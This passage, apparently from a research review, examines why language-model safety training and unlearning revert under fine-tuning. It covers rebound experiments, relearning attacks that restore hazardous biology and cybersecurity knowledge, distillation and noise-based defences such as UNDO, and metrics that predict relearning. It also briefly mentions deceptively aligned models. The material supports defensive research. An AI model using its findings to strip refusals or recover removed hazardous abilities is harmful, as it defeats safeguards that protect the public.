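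The asymmetry therefore seems real, but it needn't come from the amount of pretraining data, which this experiment didn't vary. All the snapshots came from the fine-tuning stage, and going back could be easier simply because the later snapshot had already passed through the earlier one's state. The experiment also trained each model to imitate its target directly, which most harmful fine-tuning doesn't do.

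### Rebound

Rebound is the more surprising effect. A model with more safety training starts out safer, but after the same harmful fine-tuning it ends up less safe than a model with less safety training.

Ji and colleagues trained the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a question-and-answer dataset labelled for safety, in the other. A sentiment classifier scored the models' reviews, and a separate model scored the safety of their answers. Scores fell quickly to the base model's level, then more slowly. Models trained on more positive examples started with higher scores and tended to finish with lower ones.

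The pattern appeared on the film reviews with four other training algorithms, including PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. It also appeared when the negative reviews came first and the positive ones second, so it isn't specific to removing good behaviour. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first. The same was true for versions of the small model TinyLlama pretrained on more text. TinyLlama showed almost no effect after 100 billion tokens of pretraining but a clear one after 500 billion.

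The effects of size and pretraining in these comparisons may have a simpler explanation. Larger and better-trained models usually learn more from each example, so the same negative data would change them faster. The TinyLlama version with the least pretraining may have barely changed because it was bad at learning from a few hundred examples of anything.

### Whether fine-tuning leads back to the base model

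The falling safety scores don't show that the fine-tuned model is returning to the base model's distribution. A score that starts above the base model's and ends below it must pass the base model's score on the way, however different the two models' replies are. The slowdown near the base model's score isn't strong evidence of a return either. In the earlier one-weight model of refusal, the gradient towards compliance is about seven times smaller at 12% refusal than at 88%, although nothing in that model moves the weight back towards its original value.

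In an appendix, Ji and colleagues measured how many unsafe examples it took to bring a safety-trained model's outputs back close to the base model's. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe data until its KL divergence from the base model dropped below 0.01.

| Safe examples used first | Llama-2-7B: KL from base | Llama-2-7B: unsafe examples needed | Gemma-2B: KL from base | Gemma-2B: unsafe examples needed |
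|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 | 0.18 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 | 0.21 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 | 0.24 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 | 0.25 | 598 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that harmful fine-tuning can lead back to the base model. But it concerns only outputs, and the appendix doesn't specify the prompts alongside these results. The aligned models were also just base models trained on at most 10,000 safety examples. A released chat model has learnt much more since pretraining, including a conversational style that unsafe examples may leave intact.

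In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues used released chat models to extend the elasticity idea to individual training examples. They proposed that harmless examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions are far from the desired answer, do the most to reverse safety training. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 everyday instructions, choosing those with the largest gradients, those with gradients nearest the median, or a random sample. Before fine-tuning, the models gave harmful replies to 2.1% and 3.2% of the test requests.

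| Model and training examples | Harmful replies | KL from base model | KL from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, moderate gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama, moderate gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both families, the less safe models were closer to the base model, as elasticity predicts. But the least safe Llama model was still much closer to the aligned model than to the base model, even though it had become almost five times as likely to give a harmful reply.

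The change in divergence may also have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues found that the Dolly examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with moderate gradients. Chat models tend to answer at length, so training them to be brief changes their style, and this could bring their outputs closer to the base model's even if refusals stayed the same. Bach and colleagues also describe the large gradients as a format mismatch.

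Bach and colleagues also looked for a return in weight space by comparing each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights to the base weights. They used only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most within each part of the network. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for moderate ones. In part of Llama's last layer, the averages were 0.104 and 0.102, and the middle layers showed no effect. The researchers call this preliminary support for a return. But by their stated definitions, a positive cosine indicates the opposite, because gradient descent moves against the gradient and so away from the base model's weights.

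This result and the near-zero cosines that Yang and colleagues found for harmful fine-tuning give little sign that fine-tuning retraces safety training in weight space. In output space, fine-tuning can bring a lightly trained model back to its base model, but chat models can become much less safe after moving only part of the way back.

### Opposite predictions about distance

If closeness explains fragility, a model whose outputs are further from the base model's should take longer to revert. Rebound predicts the reverse, and the unsafe-data experiment supports rebound. As the number of safe examples increased from 1,000 to 10,000, Llama's divergence from its base model rose by 29%, while the number of unsafe examples needed to undo the safety training fell by 24%. For Gemma, divergence rose by 39% and the number needed fell by 35%. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, since independent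 random orderings would produce a fall at every step in both models only about once in 576 experiments.

This counts against the idea that moving a model further from its base makes its safety training more durable. But it doesn't establish that the pretraining data pull the model back. Bach and colleagues summarise the spring analogy as a force from each dataset:

$$F_i\propto|\mathcal{D}_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big).$$

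The dataset's size acts as the spring's stiffness, and the change in divergence as its stretch. On this account, models with more safety training revert faster because they are stretched further. However, a spring stretched twice as far pulls back twice as hard but has twice as far to go, so it doesn't return any sooner. The same is true of gradient descent along a single path. A model with more safety training would have to pass through the state of a model with less, which by then would be closer to the base model. If the model with more safety training still reverts first, the additional training must have changed something besides its distance from the base model.

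Training on the safe answers may have taught the model how to answer questions. The safe and unsafe answers came from the same dataset, so a base model trained on 10,000 safe answers had more practice with the format and could use the unsafe examples to learn the new content. This would also explain why rebound occurs when the negative examples come first. The explanation fits the 0.01 threshold less well, because a model that had learnt a new format should still differ from its base model.

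The difference in recovery might also come from the number of updates. Ten times as many examples normally means ten times as many updates, which can rescale the weights and so change how quickly fine-tuning alters them. If so, fine-tuning each model at its own best learning rate might remove the difference. The safety scores could also differ even if both models comply equally often, because the model trained on more examples may write clearer and more detailed harmful answers, which a scoring model may rate as worse than confused ones.

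A fairer test would give every model the same number of updates before the unsafe data, padding the smaller safety sets with neutral questions and answers in the same format. If the models with more safety examples still reverted first at every learning rate, practice and the number of updates could no longer explain the result.

Ji and colleagues suggest that developers make the amounts of training data for different alignment goals as similar as possible, so that later training doesn't overwhelm a goal with little data behind it. Yet in their experiments, models with more safety data needed fewer unsafe examples to revert. They could reply that 10,000 examples are very few compared with trillions of tokens, and that the trend would reverse with far more safety data, but none of their experiments used enough to test this.

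## Experiments that match two models' outputs and then retrain both

The elasticity experiments are hard to interpret because the models they compare differed in both their outputs and their training. A cleaner test would match the outputs of models with different training histories, then give them all the same fine-tuning. If output closeness determined fragility, the models would revert equally fast. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on models trained to lose an ability, and they reverted at very different speeds.

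### Oracle matching

In unlearning research, the ideal result is usually a model that never saw the unwanted data, called an oracle. Lee and colleagues could build an oracle because they pretrained their own small models. They then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The experiment had five steps.

1. Train an original model on data for both a wanted and an unwanted ability.
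2. Train an oracle with the same architecture, leaving out the data for the unwanted ability.
3. Train the original model to match the oracle's outputs. Call the result the converted model.
4. Train a randomly initialised model to match the oracle's outputs. Call the result the fresh model.
5. Fine-tune the oracle, the converted model and the fresh model on the unwanted data, and compare how fast each one learns.

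They did this in two settings.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each model | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Wanted ability | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Unwanted ability | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training data | 1 billion tokens each of English and Korean | About 100 million tokens of English text and all four operations |
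| Oracle's training data | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens of English text, addition and subtraction |
| Relearning | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |

The matching data covered both abilities, so on Korean text, for example, the students learned to copy the poor predictions of a model that knew no Korean. In the arithmetic setting, matching lasted 1,000 steps, as long as the original model's pretraining, with the same batch size and a higher peak learning rate. The KL divergence from the oracle fell towards zero for both students in both settings.

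The converted model nevertheless regained the unwanted ability quickly, while the fresh model learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Lee and colleagues repeated the relearning at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and took the best result an attacker could get from each model at each point in training. The converted model learned fastest on this worst-case measure and at every learning rate. The attack was strong enough to teach the ability even to the oracle, which had never had it. The oracle reached 50% accuracy on multiplication and division, according to their Alignment Forum post, also titled *distillation robustifies unlearning*.

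### What the starting weights contributed

The converted and fresh models were matched to the same teacher, on the same data and with the same training settings. Both processed Korean text during the matching, so exposure to the text can't explain the difference. They differed only in their starting weights, so something in the original model's weights must have survived the matching and sped up relearning, even though the outputs barely showed it. The forum post calls this "path-dependent inductive biases", meaning that what a model learns easily depends on how training arrived at its weights. Unlike the exact reparameterizations discussed earlier, these weights came from ordinary training.

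This is direct evidence against output closeness as the cause of fragility. The two students gave nearly the same outputs, so their KL divergences from the original model were also nearly the same and can't explain why one relearned so much faster than the other.

A large change in outputs didn't protect the models against retraining either. Lee and colleagues also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on unwanted text. After 100 steps, the original model's average loss on Korean had risen from 3.47 to 12.38 nats per token, close to the 12.45 or so that a uniform guess over its vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would give. The model still relearned Korean quickly, which would not be expected if moving the outputs further made a behaviour harder to restore. But its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99, so a developer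 who measured closeness on English alone could still have called the models before and after unlearning close.

Closeness in weights could still explain the fragility, since the fresh model began far from the original weights. Lee's *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal account, argues that most unlearning methods barely change the weights, and that fine-tuning only has to reconnect structure that is still there. This is plausible, but the relearning curves don't show what that structure is.

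The curves also don't show that the advantage is specific to the lost ability. The converted model went through both pretraining and matching, and the extra training might have helped it learn anything faster. Retraining all three models on a third language, such as Arabic, would have tested this.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind in *Lost but not erased*, a study of speech recognition. They trained models with 109 million weights on one language, then switched them abruptly to another to imitate children adopted abroad. Models switched from German to French reached 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French. The switched models had lost their German, but relearned it to a fixed standard in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models took to learn it. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started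 with English, so most of the advantage came from having learned German in particular.

Plantinga and colleagues also traced much of the advantage to the earliest layers. Swapping these layers between the German-to-French and French-only models shrank the gap in relearning speed more than swapping later layers did. The earliest layers process basic features of sound, which are also relevant to French. This suggests that an old ability can survive in parts of a network that are still used for the new task. The study matched the models' accuracy in French rather than their full output distributions, so it supports Lee and colleagues' interpretation but does not replicate their experiment.

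### Unlearn-and-Distill

A developer who had an oracle would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues asked whether an imperfectly unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead. Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, first suppresses the unwanted ability with a standard unlearning method, then trains a randomly initialised model to copy the suppressed model's outputs. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and distillation used the pretraining data without labels.

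Besides MaxEnt, the experiments included two other unlearning methods: GradDiff, which raises the loss on unwanted data while lowering it on wanted data, and RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted text in a random direction. In every case, the distilled model relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases it was nearly as slow as the oracle.

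The result depended on the teacher. RMU did worst in arithmetic, where it left 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. A student can also learn from the small probabilities that a teacher gives to other answers. In a preliminary experiment described in the forum post, the researchers trained a small model to stop telling stories about trees and distilled it into another small model, which was still vulnerable to relearning.

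A fresh start therefore removes what the old weights contained, but the teacher's outputs can put some of it back.

### UNDO

Training a new model from scratch requires a great deal of computation. Lee and colleagues proposed a cheaper variant called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them. If $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ are the weights after unlearning, the student starts from

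$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights of the kind used to initialise a network. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to remove, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, the student keeps 40% of each old weight and adds 6% of a random one. With both equal to 1, it starts completely fresh. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then repairs the student, until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted ability or finishes one pass through the pretraining data.

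To compare settings, they placed each model on a scale from unlearning alone to full retraining on filtered data:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearn}}}{P_{\text{filter}}-P_{\text{unlearn}}},$$

where $P$ is performance on the unwanted task after relearning. A score of 0 means no gain over unlearning alone, and 1 means that the model resists relearning as well as the oracle.

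Raising $\alpha$ increased both robustness and the computation needed for the repair. In the language setting, robustness increased roughly in line with computation, and even $\alpha=0.2$ slowed relearning noticeably. In the arithmetic setting, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At $\alpha=0.6$, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$.

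The method also worked with $\beta$ set to zero, where it adds no noise and only multiplies every weight by $1-\alpha$. Dividing by the same factor would undo this, so the shrinking destroys no information apart from rounding, and the added robustness must come from the repair training. But long training alone wasn't enough, since the converted model went through a full-length distillation without prior damage and stayed fragile. It seems that the damage has to be large enough for the network to rebuild much of what it does, and that the rebuilding then follows only the teacher's outputs. Lee later described damage as necessary but not sufficient.

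A commenter on the forum post called the method "brutally expensive" because reaching 50% robustness took around 30% of the computation of training from scratch. The commenter had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1%. Lee and colleagues replied that no intermediate option had existed before, and that many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run. Adding an unlearning step first would take those developers little extra computation.

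### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues built the Korean and arithmetic models for their experiments, so they also tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a released model with about 2 billion weights. They used WMDP, whose multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They applied an unlearning method, either MaxEnt or RMU, followed by UNDO with $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0$. They then retrained the resulting models to recover the knowledge, using several data mixtures, text formats and learning rates. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects with either unlearning method.

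It also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by almost five points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general performance. MMLU accuracy after repair fell as the damage increased, from 49% at $\alpha=0.25$ to 37% at $\alpha=0.35$ and 25% at $\alpha=0.6$. The undamaged model scored 55%, and guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

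Lee and colleagues blame insufficient repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google used to pretrain the model, whereas the small models had needed 20% to 35% at the same $\alpha$ of 0.6. This explanation is reasonable, but finding out whether the method works well on large models will require a much longer repair.

### How closely the outputs matched

Two models can have a KL divergence near zero on the matching data and still differ in ways that could help one of them relearn. Suppose the oracle gives the correct next Korean token a probability of 0.0001 and the converted model gives it 0.001. If we group all other tokens together, the divergence is only about 0.0007 nats, yet the converted model's initial loss on that token is 2.3 nats lower. The forum post describes the initial differences as minimal, so a large average gap is unlikely, but a small one could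 still help with relearning.

The match may also fail on text outside the data used for matching. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, trained nine small language models on invented facts, applied several unlearning methods, and compared the results with models retrained without the facts. Some unlearned models matched the retrained ones well on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases of the same facts, however, their loss averaged 2.82 nats below the level for a model that had never learned the facts, so they clearly retained some of the information. Lee and colleagues matched outputs on whole pretraining corpora, a much broader test than a few phrasings, but their result concerns outputs on ordinary Korean text and arithmetic problems and doesn't establish that the models agree on every input.

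Exact agreement with the oracle would be an odd standard, because retraining doesn't give the same model twice. When Yang and Yeung retrained their comparison models, the loss on individual facts typically varied by up to 0.93 nats between runs. Two models that had never seen a fact could therefore differ in their loss on it by more than the small gap in the Korean example would add on average.

### Learning rates, optimizers and later tests

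Taking the worst case over ten learning rates rules out the objection that the fresh model only seemed durable because the attacker used the wrong learning rate. The optimizer matters too. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several unlearned models and a retrained one with different optimizers at the same learning rate. Plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any of them, and Adafactor ruined general performance in all of them, so neither result shows which model is more robust. A full worst case would also have to vary the optimizer and let the attacker rescale the weights first.

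As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an exact replication of oracle matching, but some studies report similar patterns. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), Llama 2 models that had unlearned facts about fictional authors quickly recovered them under several standard methods, while a model retrained without the facts resisted best. The models did not start with equal outputs, so this result extends only the practical finding to a larger model.

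*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a more direct test of what remains inside an unlearned model, an attack that trains the model to reproduce the original model's internal activations on the unwanted data. After unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on that data, the attack restored accuracy almost completely. The paper concludes that the internal representations had stayed essentially intact. However, training towards the original activations might also rebuild representations that had been lost. To separate the two explanations, the same attack would have to be run on a fresh model.

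*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) examines whether shared training eventually erases such internal differences. Pairs of small image classifiers began with identical weights, learned two groups of handwritten digits in opposite orders, and then trained on identical data. After 50,000 shared updates, each pair's accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average, but their internal representations still differed measurably. The two classifiers also disagreed on 2.9% of images, so their outputs had not fully converged. Mutlu didn't test relearning, so the internal differences may have no effect on fragility.

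### Whether the result carries over to refusal

Lee and colleagues removed abilities, whereas safety training mostly teaches a model not to use abilities it keeps. Some evidence suggests that the two behave alike under attack. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could recover most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had supposedly removed. This resembles the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning, and they question whether unlearning differs from ordinary safety training in this respect. If they don't differ, an aligned model would be like the converted model, which still had the old ability even though its outputs had changed.

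It is less clear that a randomly initialised student trained to copy an aligned model would resist harmful fine-tuning. A model that has never learned Korean must acquire a vocabulary and a grammar, whereas a student that has always refused harmful requests can already follow instructions and knows a good deal of chemistry and computing from harmless text. Fine-tuning might only need to change when it refuses, so the student could lose its refusals almost as fast as the aligned model. Its harmful answers might be vaguer, though, because the aligned model would rarely have revealed the details.

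To test this, researchers would need to train a new model from scratch to copy the aligned model's outputs on both harmful and harmless prompts. They could then give both models the same harmful fine-tuning and measure how often each complies separately from how useful its answers are. If the aligned model started complying much faster, the weights it inherited from the base model would be responsible. If both changed at the same speed, that would suggest that safety training can be fragile without the base model's weights. It would not show that closeness in outputs causes the fragility, because the two models would also share the same general abilities.

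Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Lee speculates that distillation into a fresh model might help with a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves safely while keeping unsafe tendencies, because the student would learn only the behaviour on display. In the LessWrong discussion of *distillation robustifies unlearning*, one person replied that it was too early to conclude whether distillation transfers alignment properties.

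The nearest existing test matched refusal rates. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights, each on a different 500 million tokens, such as ordinary web text or text about safety. All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal. Afterward, the web and safety copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

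Lu and colleagues then trained both copies on the same 60,000 ordinary preference comparisons using DPO, which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The gap also appeared with reinforcement learning on a simple mathematics task, and in a second model family. The safety text gave this protection only when it came last in pretraining, and the protection almost vanished when the text made up a much smaller share of the training.

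This is good evidence that models with similar refusal rates can differ in how easily they lose their refusals. But similar refusal rates don't imply similar output distributions. If each model always gives its more likely reply, one that refuses with probability 0.99 and one that refuses with probability 0.6 both count as refusing, although the KL divergence from the first to the second is 0.46 nats. The safety copy might have given refusals a higher probability. Measuring the KL divergence between the two copies on harmful prompts, before the final training, would show whether their outputs were similar.

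Other studies also find that safety data in pretraining affects how well refusals survive, but they did not match the models' outputs first. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they added safety data to the pretraining of models with 1.7 billion weights. After fine-tuning on mathematics, models given this data from the start or after 20% of pretraining were safest under ordinary sampling, but the models already differed in safety before fine-tuning.

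*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a larger effect from teaching a model during pretraining to reflect on safety. Harmful fine-tuning raised compliance above 75% in two comparison models, but compliance stayed low in the model taught to reflect. However, the test prompts ended with a special token that triggers the reflection, and the fine-tuning prompts didn't include it. An attacker who added the token to the fine-tuning data might raise compliance much more.

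## Which measured distance predicts how easily a model reverts

If closeness makes safety training easy to remove, some measure of the distance between the original and altered models should predict how quickly the altered one reverts. Several groups have tested this by measuring such distances for many models and then comparing them with the effects of further training. The distance between weights predicts relearning fairly well in small image classifiers but poorly in language models, where it seems to matter more which weights changed. KL divergence has its best record in predicting how much a model forgets while learning a new task, which is a different question.

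### Weight distance in image classifiers

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied how models unlearn individual training pictures. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training pictures, then chose 500 pictures of aeroplanes for it to forget. They chose atypical ones because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it has trained on that picture. A model retrained from scratch without these pictures classified only about half of them correctly.

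They applied twelve unlearning methods to the original model, then fine-tuned each resulting model on the retained pictures alone. With several methods, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. The unlearned models must therefore have kept some information about the forgotten pictures in their weights.

SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, resembles safety training with a KL penalty. It keeps the KL divergence from the original model small on the pictures to retain and makes it large on the pictures to forget. It was also hard to tell from the outputs that the forgetting would not last. When Siddiqui and colleagues used each model's loss to guess whether a picture had been in the training data, they were right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, where chance is 50%. The test was simple,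 and a stronger one might have found a difference.

Distance in the weights was a better predictor of reversion. SCRUB and the other methods that failed badly had moved the weights only a short distance from the original model. The older methods that did better had moved them further, partly because they penalised large weights, which shrank them.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested linear mode connectivity, the property that models on the straight line between two sets of weights all perform well. They mixed the original weights $\theta_0$ with the unlearned weights $\theta_u$,

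$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_u,$$

and measured accuracy as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. Between the original model and the SCRUB model, accuracy stayed high all the way. Between the original and the retrained model it collapsed in the middle, which researchers call a barrier. The older methods with some resistance to relearning also produced barriers.

### Pushing the weights away

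Siddiqui and colleagues then designed three methods to separate the two models. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retained pictures. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model a distance of about 66. Weight Dist Reg adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning, or CBFT, creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the two models.

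On CIFAR-10, the first two methods resisted relearning much better than the older ones. After one pass of training with Weight Distortion, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 43.5%, and fine-tuning on retained pictures raised it only to 61.1%. The best comparison is an older method that trains on the retained pictures while shrinking the weights. With that method, the model had forgotten nothing after one pass, but after 100 passes accuracy on the forgotten pictures had fallen to 41.8%, and fine-tuning raised it to 66.1%.

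CBFT produced a larger barrier than the other methods, but it moved the weights less and was worse at resisting relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider L2 distance the more reliable predictor. However, CBFT resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, so which measure predicts better may depend on the data.

There were other exceptions. On Imagenette, a set of larger pictures, the model trained with Weight Dist Reg still classified 84.4% of the forgotten pictures correctly before any relearning, compared with 67.5% for the retrained model. During fine-tuning on retained pictures, its accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell to 73.9%, while SCRUB's rose from 85.7% to 93.4%. When Siddiqui and colleagues reused their settings on a network twice the size, Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance, perhaps because they had not retuned it. The most resistant methods also had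 the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but they change more than distance. Adding noise to a network and repairing it with retained data closely resembles UNDO, and the benefit may come from rebuilding the network without the images it was meant to forget. Distance alone is easy to produce, because rescaling a model can move its weights arbitrarily far without changing its outputs.

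### Where the weights moved

*Distance Is Not Enough* argues that in language models the location of the change matters more than its size. It proposes a score called the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), which requires no fine-tuning to calculate.

The score starts from how active each input to a layer is. Let $x_j^f$ be the typical size of input $j$ when the original model reads the text to forget, and $x_j^r$ its typical size on the text to retain. For the weight $W_{ij}$ that multiplies this input, define

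$$\mathcal{F}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad \mathcal{R}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}.$$

A large $\mathcal{F}_{ij}$ marks a weight that matters mostly for the text to forget, and a large $\mathcal{R}_{ij}$ one that matters mostly for the text to retain. If $D$ contains the squared change in every weight, then

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal{F},D)-\cos(\mathcal{R},D),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the changes are in exact proportion to the importance.

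Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input is four times as active on the text to forget as on the text to retain, and the second's is four times as active on the text to retain, so $\mathcal{F}=(4,0.25)$ and $\mathcal{R}=(0.25,4)$. An unlearning method that changes only the first weight scores about 0.94, while one that changes both equally scores zero, however large the change.

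This score should predict relearning because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is proportional to input $j$. If retained text hardly activates that input, fine-tuning on it hardly moves the weight, so the change made by unlearning survives. The argument is weaker against an attacker who has some of the forgotten text, because that text activates the input.

The main test used 30 models, made by applying five unlearning methods to two small Llama models with three sizes of forget set. The forget sets contained facts about fictional authors. After one pass of fine-tuning on forgotten and retained text together, the researchers measured how much of the forgotten answers each model could again complete by itself. They calculated rank correlations between the models' scores and this recovery, where −1 means that models with higher scores always recovered less. They also repeated the calculation without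 Forget-Retain Pruning, one of the five methods, because it came from the same paper and follows the same principle as FRAG.

| Models compared | L2 distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| The 24 from other methods | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| Of those 24, the 12 with 1 billion weights | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| Of those 24, the 12 with 3 billion weights | +0.13 | −0.71 |

The reported correlation for FRAG needs checking, because the paper's own data don't reproduce it. An appendix lists the distance, FRAG score and amount recovered for each of the 24 models from other methods. In these data, the rank correlation between distance and recovery is −0.10, as reported. The correlation between FRAG and recovery is only about −0.3, or −0.38 if ties between rounded scores are broken as favourably as possible. The reported correlation may come from scores calculated with different settings,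 but for now FRAG's advantage over distance is less certain than the headline figures suggest. *Distance Is Not Enough* also acknowledges that the score mostly distinguishes pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from methods that change all the weights slightly, and hardly separates those methods from each other.

Methods other than FRAG also provide evidence against L2 distance. In the larger Llama model with the largest forget set, an older pruning method moved the weights by 191.8, while NPO, which trains the model to avoid the forgotten answers, moved them by 2.6. Fine-tuning restored almost as much after pruning (0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1) as after NPO (0.34). Weights can also move far with little unlearning. In a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, random noise moved them by 404 but lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

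Linear mode connectivity was an even worse predictor. Of the 46 language models tested, 42 had no barrier between the original and unlearned weights, so the measure could not rank them. The four exceptions all came from the older pruning method.

The correlation also depends on how FRAG measures importance. When the researchers replaced its activation-based measure with squared gradients, a rough estimate of the Fisher matrix, the correlation on 15 models changed from −0.92 to +0.57, which has the wrong sign. This result does not test Springer and colleagues' Overlap Score, which uses the Fisher matrix to assess damage after fine-tuning.

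Fine-tuning soon restored forgotten material in all of the unlearned models. After ten passes of fine-tuning on forgotten and retained text, the model unlearned with Forget-Retain Pruning could complete 0.75 of the forgotten material, compared with 0.82 for the model unlearned with NPO and 0.37 for a model that had never trained on that material. A good score therefore predicts slower relearning but does not mean that the material is permanently forgotten.

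For safety training itself, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also finds that the direction of weight changes matters. It tracked aligned models' weights during harmless fine-tuning and found that as the models lost safety, their weights drifted further towards what it calls danger directions. It scores each training example by how much more the example pushes the weights in those directions than in safe ones. The score predicts the risk of particular fine-tuning data but doesn't measure whether one aligned model is more fragile than another.

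### Which changes fine-tuning reverses first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks for the fragile changes in a model's activations instead of its weights. The researchers recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it processed the text it was meant to forget, then calculated their principal components. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

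Unlearning changed the activations mainly along the dominant components. Relearning then reversed those changes first, often by more than 90%, and reversed much less of the change along the minor components. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change along component $k$ that $T$ steps of relearning reverse is about

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% of the change along the second.

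This could explain fragility without relying on an overall distance. Gradient descent changes a model fastest along the dominant components, so a short unlearning run mostly changes those, and a short relearning run can change them back just as fast. The formula assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant components as the forgotten text, which is reasonable when an attacker has similar text.

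The researchers tested the idea with Minor Component Unlearning, which removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. For comparison, they removed the same number of middle-ranking or random components. They then fine-tuned each model on 80% of the unlearned material and tested it on the other 20%. The table shows accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would give 25%.

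| Components removed | Cybersecurity, before relearning | Cybersecurity, after | Biology, before relearning | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Middle-ranking | 19.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 29.3% |
| Random | 19.9% | 37.6% | 21.6% | 29.7% |

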